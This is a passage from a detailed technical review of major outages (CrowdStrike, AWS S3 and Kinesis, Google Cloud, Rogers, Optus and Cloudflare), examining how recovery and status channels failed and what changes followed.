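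Thousands of organizations could start repairs at the same time, which is probably why most computers were back within days. This also made each organization's recovery depend on its own technicians and records of recovery keys. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers, but without customers' technicians, even 500 engineers would have needed nearly a year and a half of eight-hour days, with no days off, to repair all the computers.

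Late on Friday, July 19, less than a day after the release, United Airlines announced that most of its systems had recovered, according to *Microsoft*, an article in the trade publication CRN. It was still warning passengers of further delays on Saturday, GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported. Delays continue after an airline's computers are working again because its aircraft and crews are still in the wrong cities.

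### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the particular fault in several places. Its build software now rejects a new sensor version if the number of inputs doesn't match the number of fields. The company also corrected the number of inputs to 21. It began testing each field with something other than a wildcard, and testing every new rule rather than only the first of each type. Any one of these measures would probably have caught the mistake.

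CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to receive them. Customers who wait give up some protection against the newest attacks, but others can find faults in the rules first.

Staging limits the number of computers that crash, but someone still has to repair those in the first group. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not include a way for the sensor to automatically return to its previous rules after a crash. Such a fallback might have been possible, because the folder often contains several versions of Channel File 291. Some of the crashed computers may still have had a usable older version.

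### Quick Machine Recovery

In response, Microsoft announced a program of changes to Windows in November 2024. The change most relevant to the CrowdStrike problem is Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer download a repair when it can't start. Microsoft released it in August 2025, according to the company's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

According to Microsoft's technical documentation, *Quick machine recovery*, a computer that fails to start several times switches to the recovery environment, connects to the network and searches Windows Update, the service that delivers ordinary Windows updates. If it finds a repair, the computer installs it and restarts. If Windows still doesn't start, the computer returns to the recovery environment and searches again. Meanwhile, Microsoft analyzes data from the crashes, and a response team writes and tests the repair, according to *Get started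 with quick machine recovery in Windows* (Ameser, 2025).

The recovery environment is a second way into the machine. It doesn't load a faulty driver from the main copy of Windows, so the computer can stay up long enough to finish the download. In July 2024 this would have spared many technicians a visit, if the feature had been configured correctly.

By default, a computer with Quick Machine Recovery switched on searches for a repair once, and if it finds none, it shows the user other options. The first computers to crash in 2024 would have searched before anybody had written a repair. Administrators can set the computer to keep searching, and Ameser recommends searching every 30 minutes for up to 72 hours. The USB repair program came out about two days after the crash, so a repair that took as long to prepare would have arrived within that limit.

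The feature requires a recent version of Windows 11 and is on by default for Windows Home. Microsoft later extended this default to Windows Pro computers that no organization manages. On company-managed computers, which are the most likely to run Falcon, it is off until an administrator enables it. The feature would therefore help least where the 2024 crash did the most damage, unless companies had already enabled it.

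The recovery environment needs a network connection. In early 2026 it supported only wired connections and Wi-Fi networks with an ordinary password. Many company Wi-Fi networks require each computer to present a digital certificate. Microsoft had announced support for these networks in November 2025, but the documentation did not yet include it.

Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, notes that the feature can only install a repair that Microsoft has published and cannot roll back a change. Customers therefore depend on Microsoft to understand a fault that may lie in another company's product. Miller, an independent analyst of Microsoft's products, also expects BitLocker to still force technicians to handle some computers one by one. Patch My PC, which sells update-management software, is more optimistic. It argues that the security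 chip can unlock the disk for the recovery environment without a key if nothing about the computer's start-up has changed. This is plausible because the computer is starting its own recovery environment rather than one on an outside USB stick. But CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that encrypted computers might require the key there too, so companies would be wise to test their own machines and keep the keys within reach.

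By November 2026, administrators could manage these repairs in the same policy as their other Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (2026). They could let repairs install automatically or require approval for each one. Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) adds that new reports show which computers have recovered. If a company requires approval, the person who gives it will need a working computer and login during an outage.

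### Restore points and the move out of the kernel

In June 2026, Microsoft also released a true rollback for Windows, called point-in-time restore. It saves the state of the whole computer every 24 hours by default and keeps each copy for up to 72 hours. The user can return to one of these copies from the recovery environment without waiting for anyone to diagnose the fault. In July 2024, restoring a copy from before the update would have removed the bad file, but the user would have lost up to a day's work that was not saved elsewhere.

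This rollback faces the same obstacles as the manual repair. It requires the BitLocker recovery key, and someone must start it at the computer (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). Microsoft plans to let administrators start it remotely. The rollback was off by default on company-managed computers at release, but Microsoft plans to change this in version 26H2 of Windows 11. Vargas (2025), in *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools*, acknowledged before the release that the restored computer is not guaranteed to start.

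A company can also put off the repair. Microsoft offers temporary cloud computers that employees can use from a personal device while their laptop isn't working. This gets people back to work quickly but doesn't help with a server or a check-in kiosk.

The most thorough remedy is to keep a security program's mistakes from crashing Windows. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced that tools letting security companies do more of their work in user mode became generally available on November 17, 2026. In user mode, a fault like the one in Channel File 291 would crash only the security program, so Windows would keep running and the computer could download the corrected file.

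Security companies don't have to move everything out of the kernel, however, and Microsoft has said it will keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. The new tools reduce the need for one, but a program in user mode can't easily watch for malware that starts before user mode does. Some security code will therefore probably stay in the kernel and load early, and a mistake in it can still stop a computer from starting.

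## Amazon and Google, 2017 to 2025: status pages and repair tools that ran on the failed service

Cloud providers run many of their own tools on the services they sell, so a failed service can disable some of those tools. Amazon and Google have each had trouble with both the repair channel, which engineers use to find the fault and send commands to the machines, and the reporting channel, which the company uses to tell customers what is wrong. Losing the repair channel makes the outage last longer. If only the reporting channel fails, engineers can keep working, but customers have to find out for themselves what has happened.

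### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for other companies, such as the pictures on their websites. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time on February 28, 2017, an employee working on a billing problem mistyped a command and removed too many S3 servers in Northern Virginia, according to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). Customers who kept files there could not retrieve them until 12:26 p.m. or store new ones normally until 1:54 p.m.

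AWS's public Service Health Dashboard shows the condition of each service with a colored icon. About half an hour into the outage, S3's icon was still green, according to a message preserved in de Bruyn's *Amazon S3 down* (2017). Staff change the icons through an administration console that depended on S3, so until 11:37 they could not update the status of any individual service. They could still put a banner across the top of the page, and they posted updates on Twitter. There they explained that the S3 problem was keeping the icons from changing color, as Vanian reported that day in *Amazon's Cloud Is Having Some Issues* (2017).

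Orcutt (2017), in *Amazon S3 down*, passed on to the same mailing list a joke that Amazon kept the red icon on S3. Amazon instead blamed the console's dependence on S3. Staff got the console working 49 minutes before S3 began to return files, so they presumably worked around the dependency, though AWS does not describe how. AWS then changed the console to run in several regions, which are separate groups of data centers.

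The dashboard only informed customers. Engineers did not use it to repair S3, and AWS does not mention any difficulty in reaching the servers. A working dashboard would have spared customers some confusion, but it almost certainly would not have restored S3 any sooner.

### The restart of S3

S3 took more than four hours to recover because AWS had to restart two large subsystems. The index subsystem records where every file in the region is, and S3 can't find, list or delete a file without it. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new files and can't work without the index.

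The mistyped command removed so much of both subsystems that returning the servers, the obvious rollback, was not enough, and each subsystem needed a full restart. The index had to start first. By 12:26 it had enough capacity for customers to retrieve files again, and by 1:18 it had fully recovered. The placement subsystem took another 36 minutes.

AWS routinely removes and replaces S3 servers, and it designed the subsystems to cope with losing many of them. But it had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, so the restart and the safety checks on the index's records took longer than the engineers expected.

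AWS changed the tool used to run the command so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below the minimum it needs. AWS also brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller, separate parts called cells. A fault in one cell affects fewer customers, and engineers can rehearse restarting a cell much more easily than restarting a whole region.

A similar restart took far longer in November 2020. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), Kinesis, an AWS service that processes streams of data, failed after AWS added servers to it. Each server communicates with all the others, and the additions pushed every server over its connection limit. Engineers removed the new servers, but the old ones still held faulty routing information and needed a restart. Engineers could safely bring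 back only a few hundred of the many thousands of servers an hour. The first group returned at 10:07 a.m., and Kinesis was back to normal more than twelve hours later, at 10:23 p.m.

The Kinesis outage also stopped AWS from updating its dashboard in the usual way, this time because the posting tool relied on Cognito, a login service that had failed along with Kinesis. A backup tool with very few dependencies still worked, but it required more manual steps and the support staff didn't know it well, so their first notices were late. AWS now trains support staff on the backup tool regularly.

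### Google, June 2019: repairs over a congested network

On June 2, 2019, Google lost much of its network capacity in parts of the Americas, and its engineers had to make repairs over the remaining capacity. Part of Google's automation stops or moves programs before maintenance on their machines. That day it stopped the network's control software, which manages traffic routes between data centers.

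Three faults had to coincide, according to Google Cloud (2019). Google had configured the control software to stop during maintenance, and had marked the systems running it as eligible for a rare kind of maintenance. The third fault was a bug that let the automation stop programs in several locations at once, although the maintenance was in only one. Google had several copies of the control software in each location in case one failed, but the automation stopped them all.

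| Pacific time | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Automation begins to stop the control software | 0 |
| 11:47–11:49 | Users begin to notice | 2–4 min |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation | 1 h 16 min |
| 14:03 | The rebuilt network configuration starts to go out | 2 h 18 min |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return | 3 h 34 min |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes | 4 h 25 min |

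Google designed the network to "fail static", so it kept using its existing routes for a few minutes after the control software disappeared. When that grace period ended, the affected locations withdrew their routes to one another, and traffic had to fit into the remaining capacity. The affected regions lost the use of more than half their capacity, according to Sloss (2019), in *An update on Sunday's service disruption*.

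An alarm reached Google's engineers within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools were competing with users' traffic for the same congested lines. This was a milder circular dependency than Facebook's, because the engineers still had some of the network capacity they needed to restore the rest, though too little to work quickly. They fell back on emergency plans, which included going to secure facilities built for catastrophic failures and lowering the priority of less important traffic. These plans worked, but Google acknowledges that using them made diagnosis take longer.

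Google could have given its repair tools priority over all other traffic in advance. But as Alex Henthorn-Iwane of ThousandEyes explained in a WIRED story republished by MacSurfer, management tools can generate a great deal of traffic, and one that malfunctions can crowd out everyone else if it has priority. Reserving a small, fixed share of each line for repairs would probably be a sensible compromise. The tools could then always get through, but a faulty one could not take over the network.

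Lost configuration data delayed the recovery, as congestion did. When the automation stopped every copy of the control software in a location, the configuration data for that part of the network disappeared too. The engineers had no last known good state ready to load there, so they had to rebuild and redistribute the data. Google promised to store the configuration in each location and expected this to cut recovery time by a factor of ten. The work after the diagnosis took 3 hours and 9 minutes, so if the estimate applies to all of it, the same work would take about 19 minutes. The lost data may therefore have caused more delay than the congested tools, although Google does not report the two delays separately.

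A safeguard against possibly incorrect changes also delayed part of the recovery. Google's VPN gateways, which customers use for private connections to its cloud, had gone into a protective state, and in three regions staff had to release them from it. The gateways there did not return until 16:30.

Google also promised to let the network run longer without its control software. This is perhaps the most useful change for the engineers, because it would let them diagnose the fault while their tools still had a working network, which they could not do in a few minutes.

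AWS had a comparable outage on December 7, 2021. It keeps its monitoring, internal DNS and other essential services on an internal network, separate from the main network customers use. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, an automated attempt to add capacity set off a flood of connections that overwhelmed the devices between the two networks, according to AWS (2021). Operators immediately lost live monitoring data and had to rely on logs, which showed DNS errors. They finished moving DNS traffic to other routes at 9:28, which helped several services but did not end the congestion. The system for deploying changes was also impaired because it ran on the internal network. The devices did not fully recover until 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the outage began.

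The tools were on a separate network but were still affected, because much of their work required traffic to cross the overloaded devices. The status dashboard had a standby region by then, but the congestion kept its tools from switching to it properly, and AWS did not start posting updates successfully until 8:22.

### Google, June 2025: a working off switch and a missing status page

On June 12, 2025, a fault in Google's Service Control disabled the company's reporting channel but left its repair channel working. Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and is within the customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report.

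Google had added a new kind of quota check to Service Control on May 29. It released the code one region at a time, but the rollout did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12 and contained blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

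The code included what Google calls a red button, a prepared switch for turning off the new check. Walcer and colleagues recommend that engineers identify such a switch before any risky change and make it simple to use. They recall that Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

In 2025 the engineers began investigating within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. The switch was ready to go out about 25 minutes after the start and had reached every region within 40. It made Service Control skip the faulty check, so the blank fields no longer caused a crash. This had much the same effect as a rollback, although the new code stayed in place. It was also easier, because the engineers did not have to replace the program or correct the data first.

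The reversal took far longer than the change, even though Google had a prepared switch, working access and a quick diagnosis. Google said it would have caught the fault in testing if the new code had been behind a feature flag, a setting that turns code on for a few projects at a time. It also promised to spread global data gradually and to let requests through when a check of this kind fails.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read their policies from. Google calls this a herd effect, in which programs whose requests fail keep retrying at the same moment and prevent the database from catching up.

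The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. Each program waits for a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles after every failure. In a common version, the wait after the nth failure is anywhere between 0 and 2ⁿ seconds. Suppose that 3,200 programs (an invented figure) have each failed five times. Their next attempts are then spread over 2⁵ = 32 seconds, and the database receives on average

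3,200 ÷ 32 = 100 requests per second

instead of 3,200 at once. Since Service Control could not do this, the engineers limited how fast new copies started and sent some of the requests to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, four times as long as the off switch took to reach every region. A few products that depended on Service Control took longer still. The last of them, a service for running AI models, recovered at 6:18 p.m., according to the log of Google's notices in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

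Google's public status page was down for about the first hour of the outage because its infrastructure had failed too. Google posted the first notice at 11:46 a.m., more than 15 minutes after the off switch had reached every region. Customers in the smaller regions may have seen their services improve before Google publicly acknowledged a problem.

### What customers could do without status information

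Customers can't repair a cloud provider's service, so they first need to know whether the fault is theirs. The errors during Google Cloud's June 2025 outage made this hard to tell. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the same kind of request could time out, return a server error or be denied permission, depending on the region and how far the request got. Tests of Spotify kept returning "unauthorized" errors, which could reasonably lead an engineer to suspect a mistake in the company's own permissions and waste time reversing a harmless change.

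GitLab, which hosts software projects, worked out the cause itself. Its alarms went off at 11:06 a.m. Pacific time, and its engineers noticed that the failing services all relied on Google's storage, according to Kyrala (2025), in *Incident Review*. Google's status page still showed no problems. The engineers could not open a support case because Google's console was down, so they used email and a Slack channel. GitLab's own handbook was also offline, and staff struggled to remember the escalation procedure and the account number Google would ask for. They could not see the full extent of the damage because they kept their measurements in Google's storage.

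An earlier notice from Google would have saved GitLab some of this investigation, but probably would not have brought its services back sooner. All three of the Google zones GitLab ran in had failed, so it could not move traffic to a healthy one. Many S3 customers had the same problem in 2017. Ariel Maislos, the head of a cloud software company, said in eWeek's *AWS's S3 Facility Hit by Outage, Many Services Disrupted* that customers without a copy of their data elsewhere had to wait.

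Status information is more useful to a customer who has an alternative. The S3 outage affected one region, so a company with a second copy of its files in another region could switch to that copy. But switching takes work and carries some risk, and a company that needs an hour to switch gains nothing if S3 will be back in 40 minutes. To decide, it needs to know how widespread the fault is and how long the repair may take. A green icon is worse than no icon because it suggests that the customer should look for the fault in its own systems.

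Customers can take some measures without an explanation from the provider. In Foolish Manifesto's *The Great S3 Outage of 2017*, an engineer describes keeping a website running by shortening the time its servers waited on slow requests, including uploads to S3, so that the servers didn't all get stuck. Customers can also warn their own users. Ventrata posted a notice about Google Cloud at 11:27 a.m. on June 12, 2025, 19 minutes before Google did.

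These warnings need a channel that still works. Statuspage, Atlassian's service for hosting other companies' status pages, stayed up during the S3 outage. But it kept most of its images and styling on S3, so many of the pages looked wrong or loaded slowly, by Atlassian's own account in *A birds eye view of the Amazon S3 outage*. Customers could still read and post updates.

A provider can separate its reporting channel from its own services much more easily than its repair channel. A status page is a small website that can't control the provider's machines, so another company can host it at little cost or risk, and Cloudflare keeps its page outside its own network for this reason. An independent repair channel can control the machines, so, like Petach's emergency account, it attracts intruders. The repeated loss of status pages at Amazon and Google is therefore harder to excuse than their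 engineers' trouble with a congested network.

Support desks are harder to separate than status pages, because staff have to know who the customer is and what they have bought. During the 2021 outage, AWS customers had trouble opening support cases for almost seven hours. When Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in October 2025, the support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account data returned invalid data. As a result, the site blocked legitimate customers for nearly three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). AWS had designed the site to let customers in without the account data if that system did not respond at all.

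## Rogers 2022 and Optus 2023: telephone networks managed through themselves

Telephone companies tend to use their own service, as Amazon and Google do. Engineers at Rogers and Optus relied on their company's network to reach its routers, and many staff relied on it to reach one another. Rogers lost its network across Canada on July 8, 2022, and Optus lost its own across Australia on November 8, 2023. Both companies had to send people to the equipment and had trouble communicating while they looked for the cause.

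### Rogers: a management network that needed the core

Rogers carries mobile calls, home internet and business traffic over a single core network, a group of routers that connects its customers to each other and to the internet. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff cleaning up the settings of the routers that feed the core deleted a filter, which let in far more routing information than the core could process. The core routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

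Engineers configure and troubleshoot such equipment through a management network. At Rogers, this network ran over the core, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. When the core failed, employees working remotely could no longer reach the management network. Staff who monitored and controlled the network from the operations center had only limited access to distant routers, because the center had no backup connection through another carrier. Rogers had to send technicians to the sites. The circular dependency was part of the design of Rogers' network, whereas Facebook never explained why its out-of-band access failed in 2021.

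Rogers (2022) gave the CRTC its account two weeks after the outage. The Canadian technology site MobileSyrup, citing that account, reported that employees could not connect to the company's IT and network systems, and that some had to travel to central sites before they could start diagnosing the problem. Engineers also lost the virtual private network, an encrypted connection for remote work, according to IT World Canada.

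Rogers had a partial remedy for the loss of its staff's phones. In 2015 it had agreed with its rivals Bell and Telus that certain employees could switch to a competitor's network in an emergency by changing their SIM cards. IT World Canada reported that this let engineers carry on working. Xona reported that Rogers had too few of these cards, so it had to get more from other carriers and take them to its sites. Both accounts can be right, because the cards kept a small group in touch but Rogers needed many more people. It had put the outage in its most serious class, which requires a fully staffed emergency center, and most of its employees had only Rogers phones and internet at home.

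The incident manager opened a conference call 47 minutes after the faulty change. Half an hour later, the chief technology officer told his counterparts at Bell and Telus about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Staff reached the operations center 2 hours and 7 minutes after the change. Rogers took nearly five hours to send the extra SIM cards to remote sites, which Xona considered a long time for such a serious outage.

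### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. At first the engineers had no error logs from the crashed routers. Rogers had also made several changes during that night's maintenance, and two of them seemed like possible causes. Google's advice to roll back first and diagnose afterward is hard to follow when nobody knows which change to roll back. The engineers also concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and were slow to suspect the routers that had flooded them.

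The harmful change may also have seemed an unlikely cause. It was part of the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade, which Rogers had originally rated as high risk. After the earlier stages went well, the company's risk software changed the rating to low. Because of that rating, nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior staff.

Xona could not determine when staff arrived at the remote sites, so it is unclear how much of the 14 hours they spent traveling and how much they spent diagnosing the fault. The two are also hard to separate because the engineers needed access to the routers to read the logs. A separate management network would have given them the logs much sooner, but with several changes to choose from, they might still have reversed the wrong one first.

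Rogers had not set its routers to return to their old settings automatically if an engineer lost contact before confirming a change. Xona thought it unclear whether this would have helped with the routers that had lost the filter. The core began to fail within two minutes, so the automatic reversal would probably have come in time if the engineer had waited longer than that to confirm, but confirming at once would have kept the faulty settings in place. Either way, the crashed core routers might still have needed a restart.

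Restoring service took another 12 hours. Rogers began with its Central and East regions and limited how fast phones could register with the network, to avoid a surge. It had learned to do this from an outage in April 2021, and Xona credited the precaution with a smoother recovery. The outage ended at 7:00 a.m. on July 9.

### Optus: routers that disconnected themselves

The outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, began outside its network. Its parent, Singtel, was upgrading software at an internet exchange in North America, so Optus received its routing information through a different Singtel router. At about 4:05 a.m. Sydney time, far more routes than usual spread through the Optus network. Around 90 routers reached a preset safety limit and disconnected from the core to avoid an overload. An estimated 10.2 million subscribers lost service, according to the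 Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*.

Optus said in a Senate submission that the limit was a default setting from Cisco, which made the routers, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Cisco replied that its routers had "performed as configured". Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then Optus's chief executive, told senators that her team had not known about the setting or considered that every router might shut itself off at once.

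A limit like this makes sense for a single router, because others can carry its traffic if it disconnects before it crashes. But all 90 routers received the same flood of routes, so they disconnected together, much as Facebook's name servers withdrew together in 2021.

A router may still be working, but it can't receive commands sent over a core network it has been disconnected from. The outage made it hard for engineers to reach the network, according to EFTM's *Optus CEO before Senate* (2023), so Optus had to send staff to the sites.

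Optus had 150 engineers and technicians investigating and repairing the outage, supported by another 250 staff and five suppliers. For about six hours the engineers pursued six possible causes, including an attack, a fault in network authentication, and work that Optus itself had done overnight. They reversed that work, but the network stayed down. They then used equipment logs to trace the problem to the flood of routes, and at 10:21 a.m. they found that resetting the routers' connections restored service.

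The rollback failed because Optus reversed a harmless change. The relevant change was Singtel's, and even reversing that would probably not have been enough, because somebody still had to reset the disconnected routers.

From about 10:30, staff manually rebooted around 100 devices at 14 locations. Some routers needed a person on site, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Pretty lousy Optus chief grilled over lengthy outage*. More than half of the network's sites were working again by noon, and 99% of customers had service by 4:00 p.m. This was far less manual work than companies faced after the CrowdStrike crash, because a national telephone network depends on relatively few central routers, and Optus could visit them all in an afternoon once it knew what to do.

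Bayer Rosmarin acknowledged, in testimony quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, that the outage also made it harder for Optus staff to communicate with each other in the early hours. Optus had rehearsed losing the network in one state, Western Australia, but had no plan for losing all of it, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Facebook's drills before its 2021 outage had also not covered the loss of its whole network.

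### Crashed routers and disconnected routers

Rogers lost its management network because that network shared the fate of the core. At Optus, a protective default removed working routers from remote reach. Both companies spent slightly more than half of the outage finding out what to do:

| | Rogers | Optus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause or a remedy | about 14 h | 6 h 16 min |
| Restoring service | about 12 h | 5 h 39 min |
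| Whole outage | 26 h 17 min | 11 h 55 min |

Optus may have recovered faster partly because its routers disconnected instead of crashing. Its engineers had alerts that the number of routes had passed a limit, while the engineers at Rogers initially had no logs from the failed routers. Optus's repair was also simpler, since a reset brought the routers back, whereas Rogers first had to stop the flood. Two outages are too few to show that the limit sped up the recovery, but a router that disconnects and leaves a record is probably easier to repair than one that crashes.

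Xona criticized Rogers for having no such limit on its core routers and recommended one to every carrier. The Optus outage is a reason to choose carefully what a router does when routes exceed the limit, but not a reason to go without a limit. A carrier can also block excess routes where they enter the network. Optus did this after its outage by reconfiguring its gateway routers to stop large changes in routing information from spreading. Xona similarly recommended capping the number of outside routes that the routers around the core can pass into it.

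Independent access would have helped both companies. Rogers engineers could have read the logs and restored the filter. Optus engineers would still have had to find the cause, but could then have reset many routers without traveling.

### Emergency calls

A phone can normally make an emergency call over another carrier's network when its own is down. During both outages, many phones did not switch because some of their own carrier's towers were still transmitting. The phones stayed connected to those towers, which could not complete the call without a working core network.

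A large proportion of Rogers customers could not reach 911. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back, and some newer phones searched for another network on their own. The public version of Xona's report omits the number of calls.

At Optus, the 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically after losing their connection to the core network, which should have made phones look for another network. But some 3G towers stayed on, which is probably why calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed. Optus first reported 229 failed calls. In January 2024 it raised the figure to at least 2,697, after discovering that an employee had searched its records incorrectly. Optus had used its original list of failed calls to check on callers' welfare, so it missed 2,468 phone numbers.

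The Australian government has agreed to require carriers to shut down mobile towers that lose their connection to the core network. The shutdown needs to be automatic because the carrier may be unable to send the command during such an outage. A similar rule backfired at Facebook in 2021, but when a mobile tower shuts down, phones can make emergency calls through a rival's network, which is probably still working.

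Rogers did not notify the companies that carry 911 calls until 3 hours and 56 minutes after the faulty change. It explained that its operations center had been unable to communicate. Xona answered that the warning did not have to come from the operations center. This objection is strong because Rogers' chief technology officer had contacted Bell and Telus, which both carry 911 calls, more than two and a half hours earlier. Rogers also failed to tell customers that they might get through to 911 by removing the SIM card, which can make a phone use another network.

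Pelmorex, the company that distributes Canada's public emergency alerts, learned of the outage from the news and contacted Rogers. Rogers did not successfully broadcast another alert until 4:25 p.m. on July 9, more than nine hours after the outage had ended.

### Separate access and backup phones

Rogers has since built a separate management network with its own routers and lines. At some locations it also has out-of-band access through other carriers, including access to the routers' consoles. These are direct connections for operating a router when its ordinary network links are down. The operations center and other important sites have backup internet connections from rival companies.

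Rogers also gave backup SIM cards to everyone on its incident response and crisis teams. This is probably the cheapest of the remedies. According to Rogers' *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), the company credited customers with five days of fees, worth about 150 million Canadian dollars, so one day of fees is worth about $30 million. Suppose that 500 employees each need a backup line at $50 a month (both figures are invented). The annual cost is

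500 × $50 × 12 = $300,000

or 1% of one day's fees.

The most expensive remedy is a separate core for the mobile network. Rogers put the cost at $261 million, while Xona's public report gives no price for the management network. With two cores, a fault in one should leave either mobile or fixed-line service running, so employees could still communicate even without a rival's SIM card. But Rogers would have more equipment to maintain, and a faulty change made to both cores at once could still disable them.

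Xona found that many large carriers share a core as Rogers did, and that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. In a statement filed with Canada's Competition Tribunal, a Rogers witness argued that the company's existing safeguards would not have prevented such an outage at any carrier with a shared core. That may be true of those safeguards, but it doesn't show that a shared core makes such outages unavoidable.

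By July 2024, Rogers had confirmed to the regulator that it had implemented all the measures, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024). The separate management network and the backup SIM cards were therefore in place well before 2026. It is less certain that the second core was finished, since Xona had described it as still in progress. Xona had also found that Rogers had introduced some automatic rollbacks on its core routers but was still investigating one for routers that lose contact with engineers.

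Emergency roaming, which lets customers connect to another carrier when their own network fails, is harder to guarantee. Rogers and 11 other Canadian companies signed an agreement in September 2022 that covers roaming, mutual assistance and public warnings. The agreement is not binding, and Xona doubted that the other carriers would have had room for more than 10 million Rogers mobile customers. Phones would also have to disconnect from the failed network's towers, and many did not in 2022. Xona therefore recommended testing roaming with the towers running and the core network down.

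### What Australia required

The Australian government commissioned Richard Bean to review the Optus outage, and in April 2024 it accepted all 18 of his recommendations, one of them only in principle. Bean recommended requiring carriers to be able to use their network management tools remotely when the core fails. According to the Australian Government (2024), Optus had indicated that it was already arranging this. The government left the details to an industry code, which it expected within twelve months of the start of drafting.

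This requirement covers what both companies lacked and leaves each carrier free to choose its own equipment. But a carrier could formally satisfy it with an emergency network that nobody has tried during a real loss of the core. Rogers held emergency drills before 2022, but they did not expose the missing backup connections or the shortage of SIM cards.

By October 2025, the government had fully implemented 13 of the 18 recommendations and was working on the other five, according to the *Opening Statement* of the communications department, DITRDCSA. The same statement gives Optus's fine for failing to carry emergency calls as 12 million Australian dollars. In 2026 the government began a review of emergency-call law, with a final report due by March 2027, according to the Australian Government's *Review beginning Triple Zero system*. The review was essentially the last of Bean's recommendations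 left for the government to address, according to iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*.

The rule on remote access is therefore probably in place, but this evidence is indirect, and a recommendation that the government has addressed may still be unfinished. For example, Bean also recommended that carriers be ready to help each other during outages, as in Canada. The Triple Zero Custodian (2026), a new government overseer of the emergency-call system, noted in its progress report to the end of January 2026 that carriers were still working on these arrangements. The government had accepted emergency roaming only in principle, because carriers doubted that their networks had enough capacity.

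Optus had another failure of emergency calls in September 2025, during a firewall upgrade. The failure resulted in two deaths, and a review found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade (Manekar and Lahiri, Reuters, 2025).

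## Cloudflare, November 2025: locked control panels and the emergency access built afterwards

Like Rogers and Optus, Cloudflare depends on its own services, because its security products guard its internal tools. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file disrupted much of its customers' web traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare had an earlier, good version of the file, but its engineers took more than two hours to identify the file as the cause. For much of that time, many customers could not log in to the control panel.

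### A file that exceeded its limit

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to tell bots from people by scoring each request on a set of traits, called features. A database query generates the list of features every five minutes, and software sends the resulting file to every machine in the network so that the model keeps up with new attacks.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure. The change gave the query access to a second, underlying copy of the table it read, so it began to list features twice. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), explained that the query had never specified which copy to read because only one had been accessible until then.

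The traffic software, which handles every request, reserves memory for at most 200 features and normally uses about 60. The bad file had more than 200, although Prince wrote that it had doubled in size, which would give only about 120. The software couldn't handle a file over the limit, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got an error page. Cloudflare was also still running an older version of the software, which kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real visitors too.

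ThousandEyes (2025) found that the errors came from Cloudflare's servers and not from lost network connections, so engineers could still send a repair over the network.

### Signs that pointed to an attack

For a while the fault came and went. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Each new file spread quickly to every machine, so the whole network could fail, recover five minutes later and then fail again.

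Staging the database change made the fault harder to trace. In a staged rollout, normally only the machines with the new version fail, which helps engineers find the cause. Here, the file produced by the database change went everywhere at once, so the failure was worldwide and switched on and off. Internal errors rarely look like this, but an attack in waves might. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and staff in the incident chat feared that this was another.

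Then Cloudflare's status page went down. Amazon and Google had lost their status pages because their own services failed. Cloudflare's page runs entirely on another company's equipment, so some engineers reasonably suspected that someone was attacking both Cloudflare and its status page. The timing was a coincidence, but Prince did not explain why the page had failed.

The first visible symptom, errors from Workers KV, was also misleading. Engineers tried to restore this storage service, which many other Cloudflare products rely on, by redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts. But it was failing only because its requests passed through the crashing traffic software. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed the network by using large amounts of computing power to record the crashes.

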